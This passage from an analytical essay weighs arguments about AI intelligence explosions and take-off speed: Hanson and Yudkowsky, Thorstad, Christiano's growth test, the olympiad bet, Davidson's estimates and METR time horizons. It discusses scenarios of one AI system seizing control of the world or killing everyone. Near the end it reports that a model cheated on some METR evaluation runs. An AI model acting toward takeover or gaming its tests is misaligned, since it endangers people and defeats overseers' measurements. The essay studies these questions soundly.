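The list lets people agree with part of the case. Someone might expect programming ability to improve quickly while medicine lags because clinical trials take years. The list also shows a difficulty in defending Bostrom this way. He answered the last question by estimating that the passage to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. If his equation is only an illustration, that estimate needs other support.

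Bostrom was sceptical about giving a machine a single score. He wrote that even if we could establish that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, because it might consist of special-purpose programs that solve IQ questions and do little else. He thought that researchers might develop better measures for machines, but that we still wouldn't know what a superhuman score meant for a machine's ability to achieve anything of practical importance. His case for worrying therefore has to rest on particular abilities, such as hacking and strategy, and on reasons to expect them to improve together.

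Davis supported his doubts about power with comparisons between animals. Elephants have bigger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent compared with them, and squirrels are much faster than turtles but don't rule over them. MIRI answered that the gap between AI and people could be far larger. Bostrom had argued that physics allows a speed-up of at least a millionfold over the human brain. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. That would be a large advantage in a conflict, even if running faster only saves time, as Davis had remarked.

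According to the reply, however, thinking may not be what holds a project back. If the next discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the machine has to wait for somebody to build one, which gives people time to notice. A millionfold advantage in thought therefore becomes a much smaller advantage in any work that depends on construction, experiments or people's decisions.

MIRI also defends the use of vague quantities with the example of a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who notices that good ideas lead to more good ideas and that writing preserves them. He predicts that if writing spreads, society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. Nobody could have measured that quantity, and historians would now divide it into many separate developments, but the merchant would have been right. The example shows that a loosely defined term can support a true prediction, although the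 merchant couldn't have known whether the process would take a century or five thousand years.

### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about explosions in blog posts in 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. They used "foom" for the event Yudkowsky expected, a fast and local rise in an AI's capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years, and "local" meant that one system would leave everything else far behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of how this is supposed to begin. A small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds and applies a big innovation in its AI's architecture (the overall design of the software).

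Hanson doubted that any such innovation exists. In his 2011 summary of the debate, he called powerful architectural insights "quite rare" and expected superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast amounts of knowledge and computing power. He restated the argument after Bostrom's book appeared in 2014. By "intelligence" he means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Most tasks use many mental modules, each with a particular job. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks, or that is good at inventing things, probably needs thousands of good modules. On this view, intelligence is only a name for having many good modules, so a programmer could not improve it by changing any one part.

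Hanson replied that the common factor in people's IQ scores, which seems to count against this view, would appear even if the quality of each module varied independently. Suppose a brain has 100 modules and each task uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, half of those each task uses, so people's scores on the two tasks will have a correlation of about 0.5. A psychologist would find a strong common factor although nothing in the brain is general. Making one module better would help with half the tasks, but only slightly, because each task also depends on 49 other modules.

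This shows that test scores can correlate without a general faculty, although a general faculty would produce the same correlations. We therefore can't tell from people's test scores whether a machine's designers could find one general faculty to improve.

Hanson also asked why one project would innovate faster than everyone else put together. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to write better software. A team that makes an improvement usually sells access to it, which helps other people but also earns money for the next project, income the team would lose by keeping the improvement to itself. Better software may make it easier to write better software, but if so, it probably helps outsiders almost as much as the project. Hanson compared the fear of a lone superintelligent machine to a fear in the year 1000 that a blacksmith might build an industry by himself and threaten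 the town with it, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

This is an argument against a local explosion, which Chalmers's conclusion doesn't require. His G could rise through the combined work of many companies, each using the others' tools. Hanson himself expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve one another very quickly. The argument is also weaker when a company can sell the use of an improved system without revealing how it works. The company can then also use its best system for its own research before anyone else has access. The size of its lead depends on how soon rivals make the same discovery.

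### One learning method, many skills

Hanson's argument assumes somebody has to improve the modules more or less one by one. If a single learning method builds all the modules, improving it could improve many skills at once. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky defended the idea of general learning in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

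Yudkowsky's example is the prediction of coin tosses. One possible rule is always to give heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Another is Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this chance of being heads:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule will be almost as good as the first rule after a couple of hundred tosses, and it will work just as well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it can't learn a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, and will keep giving heads about 50%. A person will soon notice the alternation. The ideal predictor on which AIXI is based would eventually find any pattern that a short program can describe.

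Laplace's rule works for more coins than the fixed guess because it learns better, without anyone giving it knowledge of a particular coin. As Chollet said, every rule still fails in some imaginable world, but Yudkowsky replied that our world has patterns. The example shows that one learning method can be more general than another, but not how much of the difference between AI systems, or between AI and people, comes from the learning method rather than from accumulated knowledge.

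The evidence from real systems has been mixed. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, played Go against itself for three days and became far better than any human. It had a simpler design than its predecessor and used no records of human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the right method can do without centuries of human learning. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly.

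Language models are harder for Hanson to dismiss as narrow. A single training method produces a system that can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and improvements to the method often help with all of these. But the models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which supports his view that accumulated knowledge matters.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post written when GPT-4 was new, reviews what the two men said between 2008 and 2013 and judges whose expectations had held up better.

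| Subject | Yudkowsky's expectation | Hanson's expectation | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand | Almost no chance of success | A promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| Whether AI or computer copies of human brains would come first | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Whether AI systems could share what they had learned | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
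| Whether one project's improvements would help others | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What would drive progress | Mostly better algorithms | Much more from computing power | Hanson |
| Whether AI would need accumulated human knowledge | Much less, with the right design | Yes, a great deal | Too unclear to call |

The post concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky's worst miss was about computing power. He had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's, but progress in the following years depended on vastly more powerful machines. The post also finds that progress came from many small improvements, as Hanson expected, rather than the roughly ten deep insights that Yudkowsky had suggested might be enough.

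Some of these verdicts are disputable. Two commenters would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because developers can't easily transfer knowledge from inside one language model to another and mostly train new models from scratch. One of them also thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on the generality of AI designs, and Hanson on the importance of computing power and large investments.

The generality of language models counts against Hanson's claim that there is no one place to improve intelligence. But methods spread between companies and the computers are expensive, which makes it less likely that a small team could race ahead of the world. By the time of GPT-4, events had therefore weakened Hanson's picture of the mind more than his conclusion that no single project would pull far ahead. There was still little evidence about what happens when AI systems do most of the work of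 improving AI, because people were still doing nearly all of it.

### Whether the growth would last

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach our level of it. He doubts that their intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. Ordinary exponential growth may not be fast enough for an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Rapid growth also often stops. In 1960, the world's population had been growing faster and faster, and a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

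Chalmers's main evidence that growth would continue was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He wrote that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things was enough for one to design a computer and the other to design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still unable to design a computer.

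Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and speak only of design ability, but Thorstad argues that the Turing example would still fail. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. Thorstad is right that the example can't support Chalmers's second premise, which has to hold for generation after generation of machines.

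He also gives reasons to expect growth in any ability to slow down. Good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Physical limits also slow progress, as they have for makers of computer chips, whose transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

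A bottleneck can also limit how much a process speeds up. If nine-tenths of the work of improving an AI took no time, and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would go only ten times as fast. This is a strong argument against an explosion within days but a weaker one against an explosion within years, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into one year.

Thorstad's last reason is that abilities seem to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind them. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains. But the chess example depends on the scale. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score a hundred times as much. A program whose rating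 rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by that ratio. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to suggest others that grow exponentially, and this ratio is one. Both scales describe the same games, so neither can show by itself whether chess programs are exploding.

The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom's fastest scenario assumed that constant effort had been doubling the capacity of computers roughly in line with Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad points out that the research needed to sustain Moore's law increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He infers that recalcitrance has been rising, and under Bostrom's own equation rising recalcitrance would not support even exponential growth.

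For the chips themselves, his figures don't show this. Forty-three years is about 21.5 doublings, so if the effort grew eighteenfold, each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the chips did the research, and doubling their capacity doubled the effort available, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before (1.14 ÷ 2), and growth would keep accelerating despite the diminishing returns. If each doubling instead added the same amount of effort, the doublings would get quicker until about the seventh and then slow down.

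Some of Thorstad's critics have made this reply in general terms, arguing that the pace depends on whether research ability grows faster than research difficulty. The chip figures can't settle that, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't obviously do twice as much research. Thorstad notes that transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He argues that anyone who does say so has to explain what they mean by intelligence and why that kind of intelligence would bring an equal gain in the ability to design AI.

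Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper but "undersupported" in the published version. The later word fits his argument better, because he shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish sustained acceleration. Replacing intelligence with programming ability would not change that. But an unsupported prediction can still come true, so he goes further than his evidence when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

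Other replies need less growth. In a response to another critic, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that an explosion requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". That could happen after a short burst of progress that then stopped. Chalmers argued that speed and numbers might be enough even if AI came close to the limits of better algorithms. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so his argument replaces enormous growth in intelligence with enormous growth in speed. That growth would have to come from hardware, so Thorstad's points about energy, factories and raw materials would apply.

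Thorstad welcomes arguments for fearing AI that don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they have more to prove than Bostrom's did. If AI systems improve slowly, other projects have longer to compete with the leader and people have longer to respond, so it is harder to show that one system could take control of the world.

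## Fast take-off restated as economic growth

Whether a take-off would leave people time to respond depends on its speed. Paul Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher, proposed judging that speed by economic growth instead of intelligence. He calls a take-off slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval, and fast otherwise.

### The doubling test

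An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, because 1.19⁴ is about 2. One that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. So even a slow take-off, in Christiano's sense, requires growth at about six times today's rate for four years.

The four years have to be over before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every take-off would pass, since output also doubles over any four years that contain a one-year doubling. Here are two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100:

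| Year | Growth on path A | Output on path A | Growth on path B | Output on path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 20% | 147 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 30% | 191 | 8% | 125 |
| 6 | 45% | 277 | 15% | 144 |
| 7 | 100% | 553 | 100% | 288 |

On both paths, year 7 is the first year in which output doubles. On path A, output had already more than doubled over the previous four years, from 109 to 277, so the take-off is slow. On path B, it had grown only from 106 to 144, so the take-off is fast.

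Christiano expects something like path A because a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, and he thinks a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. He says this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for exceptions in economic history, meaning times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one, since output had probably not doubled in the previous 24,000 years, although the records are sparse.

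A take-off can also fail the test without any sudden jump in technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, points out that AI could improve gradually but have little economic effect until it was almost able to transform the economy. A reply offers a simple model in which AI can do any work that people do, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce.

Suppose people's output stays at 100 and AI's output triples every year. When AI's output reaches 100, the total is 200, and a year later it is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about 1, so the total rose from 101 to 200 over those four years. Even slight growth in people's output would make that a full doubling, so the take-off is slow. Now suppose AI's output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 12.5, because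 the total then goes from 112.5 to 225. Four years before that doubling began, the total was 100, so it had grown by an eighth, and the take-off is fast. AI's output grows at a steady rate in both cases, and in this model the take-off is fast if that rate is above about threefold a year and slow if it is below.

### Why "slow" can mean sooner

Christiano's restatement showed that the two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen before anyone built very powerful AI. He expects weaker systems to have radically changed the world by then. People who expect a fast take-off imagine a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. The "slow" view therefore predicts larger changes earlier. In the table, output on the slow path is ahead from year 2 onwards and nearly twice as high by the end of year 6.

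However, the table has both take-offs reach the one-year doubling at the same date. In an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected to this comparison because people who expect a slow take-off usually also expect powerful AI to arrive later. Their line might start rising only a little before the fast one peaked, and reach its own peak afterwards. He is right that the comparison depends on the dates, which the test doesn't specify. Path A could begin in 2030 or in 2090.

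Many readers took "slow" as a claim about dates anyway. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon admits to having long thought it meant a take-off that lasts more years. Raemon thinks a smooth take-off might well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because developers would use AI to help build better AI throughout, whereas in a sudden take-off they would hardly do so until near the end. Raemon worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have plenty of time, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

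One commenter recalled Christiano describing something like the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take 18 months if the original lasted 150 years. Yet the commenter remembered people recommending Christiano's view as the sensible alternative to Yudkowsky's, which they dismissed as science fiction. Another commenter thought Christiano had expected something more like five to ten years, which is still very little time to rewrite a country's laws or retrain its workers.

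The search for a better word brought out at least four questions that people had been asking with the word "fast":

1. How much calendar time will pass between one level of AI and another?
2. Will progress come in many small steps or a few large jumps?
3. Will one project leave the others behind, as Hanson doubted, or will many advance together?
4. How quickly will AI systems improve compared with people's ability to understand and use them?

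These questions can have different answers. One commenter imagined that superintelligence takes 10³⁴ calculations to train and that AI able to transform the economy takes a third as many. Progress could then be perfectly smooth, but a developer who tripled the calculations used in training every year would go from economy-transforming AI to superintelligence in twelve months, perhaps decades from now. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) treats jumps as a separate question from whether a small group could take over the world. She thinks a takeover could happen without a jump, though it seems less likely. On the fourth question, people who can learn from AI systems and work closely with them may keep up with changes that would overwhelm us today.

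Christiano's test gives a single answer to four different questions. Path B might describe a sudden discovery by one company, or steady progress by fifty companies whose products reached customers late. Some commenters recommended dropping the labels and instead estimating the time between a named starting point and end point, because one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months.

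### Whether output would register the change

Yudkowsky's main objection to the test is that the decisive event may never appear in the growth figures. He expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year, with no year of much faster growth, until an AI kills everyone within seconds.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that institutions limit economic growth more than technology does. By 2021 researchers could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went to getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design work in an hour would add very little to output. He imagines a company whose technology could both end the world and drive a car safely, and in his scenario the world ends a few years before regulators approve the car.

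Yudkowsky also denies that a system with nearly all the technology must have a large part of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain, but they have come nowhere near reaching the moon. A nuclear chain reaction shows that a small change in a cause can hugely change its effect. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds, while at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a threshold of this kind.

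Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee. He also argues that if some system could improve itself enough to transform the world in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have transformed the world first. On his view, AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not thousands of times faster. He finds it improbable that every country would refuse to let AI build factories, solar panels, robots and data centres.

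The reply about slower predecessors is a good one if self-improvement gets easier gradually. It doesn't help if there is a threshold, as there is in a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows exponentially at 1.001. Christiano doesn't believe in such a threshold for self-improvement, but neither man had direct evidence about one. He accepted that a sudden take-off would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started.

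I think Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a good objection to the test, even if Christiano is right about AI. Two worlds with identical machines could get opposite results because regulators in one issued permits faster.

Output is also an insensitive measure of what machines can do. Suppose AI makes half of the things people buy ten times cheaper and the rest stay the same price. If people keep buying the same mix, a basket that cost $100 now costs $55, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same income buys twice as much as it did originally. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do therefore increases what people can buy by only about 10%.

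### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how likely a fast take-off was. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano still gave it about one chance in three. In 2021 they looked for a bet that could be resolved before world economic growth showed who was right, and they had great difficulty finding one.

Christiano suggested betting on whether the world economy would grow 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, and Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't win such a bet until the world was ending. Christiano also expected income from Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, to rise smoothly, but Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that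 someone who predicts so little in advance shouldn't later claim that events proved him right. That seems fair, although someone can sincerely believe that the future is hard to predict and have no way to win bets on that belief.

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out their predictions on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky didn't offer a probability for that. The terms defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was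 geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility rather than money, and Christiano worked out the stakes with the log score. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance to an AI winning gold, twice Christiano's 8%, so a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

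In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools, as Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Three former medallists had graded its answers at 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Google DeepMind then announced the same score for a version of Gemini. *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* notes that the olympiad had checked Google's solutions but not OpenAI's. Neither model solved problem 6, so these results didn't meet the condition in Christiano's 4% prediction.

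A play-money prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which might have allowed a system built after the contest to count. Christiano explained in a comment on the market that he had been predicting whether an AI built before the contest would win. The market resolved yes, and Yudkowsky won his bit. A commenter on Christiano's original post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

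The bit's relevance to take-off is less clear. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard take-off from about 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady scaling-up of models does. That update is justified only if a gold medal is more than twice as likely in worlds heading for a hard take-off as in the others. But in the same post he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in automated proof, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded and profitable fields.

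The second assessment seems more accurate. The bet was about a date, so Yudkowsky could have won it through smooth progress that was faster than Christiano expected, as well as through a sudden leap. Google DeepMind had already reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, which suggests gradual progress, though two results are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were easy or medium by the contest's standards, and that earlier systems could already solve similar problems, though less reliably. The sixth was exceptionally hard, with only two others at its level since 2000, so failing to solve it ruled out little except extremely rapid progress.

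### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* names a start and an end for take-off, as Raemon's commenters later recommended. It measures the time from AI that could automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could automate all of them. A task counts as soon as AI can do it, even if a regulator or a cautious manager keeps a person in the job. Permit delays therefore can't turn a slow take-off into a fast one by this measure, as they can under Christiano's test.

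Davidson estimates the time by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" a developer needs to train the second system than the first. Effective compute is the amount of calculation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the calculation doubles effective compute. The speed is how much the effective compute used in training grows each year. Davidson measures both in powers of ten because growth compounds. His median distance is 3.5 powers of ten and his median speed is 1.3 per year, which gives about 2.7 years.

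| Estimate | Extra effective compute needed | Growth per year | Length of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | 6 months |
| Median | About 3,000 times | About 20 times | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | About 3 times | 16 years |

The median is short even though the model has no sudden jumps, so a person can reject Yudkowsky's threshold and still expect a take-off of a few years. But the estimates range from six months to sixteen years, mostly because the distance is uncertain. No one has yet trained an AI that can do every cognitive task, so the compute required is unknown.

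The starting point of 20% is arbitrary, as Davidson acknowledges, and starting from 10% would make the same events look slower. Anyone applying the measure also has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Even with an agreed list, showing that AI could do a job is much harder than seeing that it is doing it. Christiano's test at least uses figures that governments already collect.

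The end point of Davidson's three years matters more for the argument about superintelligence. The period ends with AI that can do every cognitive task people do, which is roughly where Bostrom's take-off begins. Davidson's three years would therefore come before the take-off that Bostrom thought might last minutes or years, and someone could accept both estimates.

Davidson's later work focuses less on replacing the three-year figure than on how far AI could speed up research into AI software, which affects the speed in his calculation. If effective compute grew by 2.6 powers of ten a year instead of 1.3, AI would cover the median distance in about 16 months.

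## Fast take-off restated as the speed of AI research

The length of Davidson's take-off depends on how fast AI research goes, and AI systems may come to do much of that research themselves. The length would then depend on how much each improvement speeds up the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had already reduced the dispute over an intelligence explosion to this question.

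### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own ability to think. It might find better algorithms, design faster chips or earn money to rent more computers, and each of these lets it do more thinking, which it can use to improve itself further. He called this cognitive reinvestment and sorted opinions about it by the size of the predicted return.

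If the return is low, self-improvement stalls. Suppose an AI does an amount of work *w* on itself and gains only log(*w*), because the easy improvements run out and each further one takes exponentially more searching. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, where it stays. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.

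A middling return leads to what Yudkowsky called combustion, a scenario he attributed roughly to Hanson. The world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest their earnings, and it has grown more or less exponentially for decades. In this scenario, AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and no single system would contribute more than a tiny part of the total.

Yudkowsky argued that the return could be high enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds don't seem to require exponentially more effort. People have also never been able to use what they gained from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He admitted that the comparison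 between species was "incredibly oversimplified". The effort evolution needed may also be a poor guide to the effort engineers need.

He illustrated the arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and their number doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further decay of fission products. If every neutron had emerged at once, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor. The speed of growth depends on both the multiplication factor and the length of each round, so a claim about fast take-off needs both numbers.

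Yudkowsky set aside his own measure of steering for this discussion because the size of the target that a search hits doesn't correspond directly to much in the historical record. He thought it wiser to reason about observable quantities, and was content to call intelligence "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains". He also warned against definitions that decide the answer in advance. For example, one writer had defined self-improvement as an increase in the length of the shortest program that describes an isolated system. One can prove that this length grows no faster than the logarithm of time, but an AI could invent powerful technology without increasing it.

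### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research

Yudkowsky left the size of the returns as an open problem. Economists have since estimated part of it, the return on research into software. They measure software efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to reach a given standard. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

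The parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.

If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 2, it needs only about 1.41 times as much research, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much and takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

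| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First five doublings, in months, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |

Thorstad's chip figures, with each doubling taking about 14% more effort than the last, correspond to an *r* of about 5.

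When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year, as both staff and computing power have grown at about that rate. They also collect estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, from which we can work out *r*:

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r* |
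|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole development process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Whole development process, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These values lie on both sides of 1, so they don't establish whether progress would speed up or slow down. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top about 0.6 times as long. One commenter complained that the paper put these estimates through a simulation and forty pages of economics without stressing enough how crude they were. That complaint is fair for any single forecast from the simulation, although the wide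 range does show readers how uncertain *r* is.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. In the model, the same computers come to run more AI researchers, but none of them is cleverer than the first. This avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. The model may also be conservative, since real systems could work on becoming cleverer as well.

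The same essay adds the second of Fermi's numbers, the time for one trip round the loop, which it calls the generation time. In the table, the doublings for *r* = 2 get shorter so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. That requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. But each trip may include running experiments, training a new model and putting it to work. If a trip can never take less than a month, efficiency stays finite at every date, however much each trip improves it. Efficiency could still double on the first trip, quadruple on the second and grow sixteenfold on the third, which is faster than exponential growth and quick enough to overwhelm most institutions.

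### The length of task an AI can do

Outsiders can't easily observe research input or software efficiency. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

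The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon. If a system succeeds half the time at eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success double whenever the task length halves, its odds are 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, and the system might need only a few minutes. Ngo's *t*-AGI also uses human time, but a *t*-AGI has to beat most experts on most mental tasks.

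By METR's figures, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. (A correction in March reduced some recent values by up to 20%.)

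Someone can therefore use figures to argue that AI progress has accelerated, without mentioning intelligence. The figures don't show why it accelerated. AI systems may have helped their developers, but the developers also spent far more on computers and staff.

The measure began to fail in 2026 because the systems became too capable for the tasks. In May, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and it considers anything above that unreliable with its present set of tasks. Longer estimates depend on how success rates fall with task length beyond the available data. Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its 50% horizon is 64 hours if its odds halve with each doubling of task length, but about 171 hours if they fall by only a third.

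In June, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated from METR's 80% figures, this gap is equivalent to a year and a half of progress. A policy that took effect at a horizon of 40 hours would apply to this model under the two higher estimates but not under the lowest.

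Longer tasks would postpone the problem, but the horizon can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system's success rate levelled off at 60% for long tasks, its curve would never cross 50%, so its horizon would be infinite even though it still failed 40% of those tasks.

### Measures from inside the laboratories

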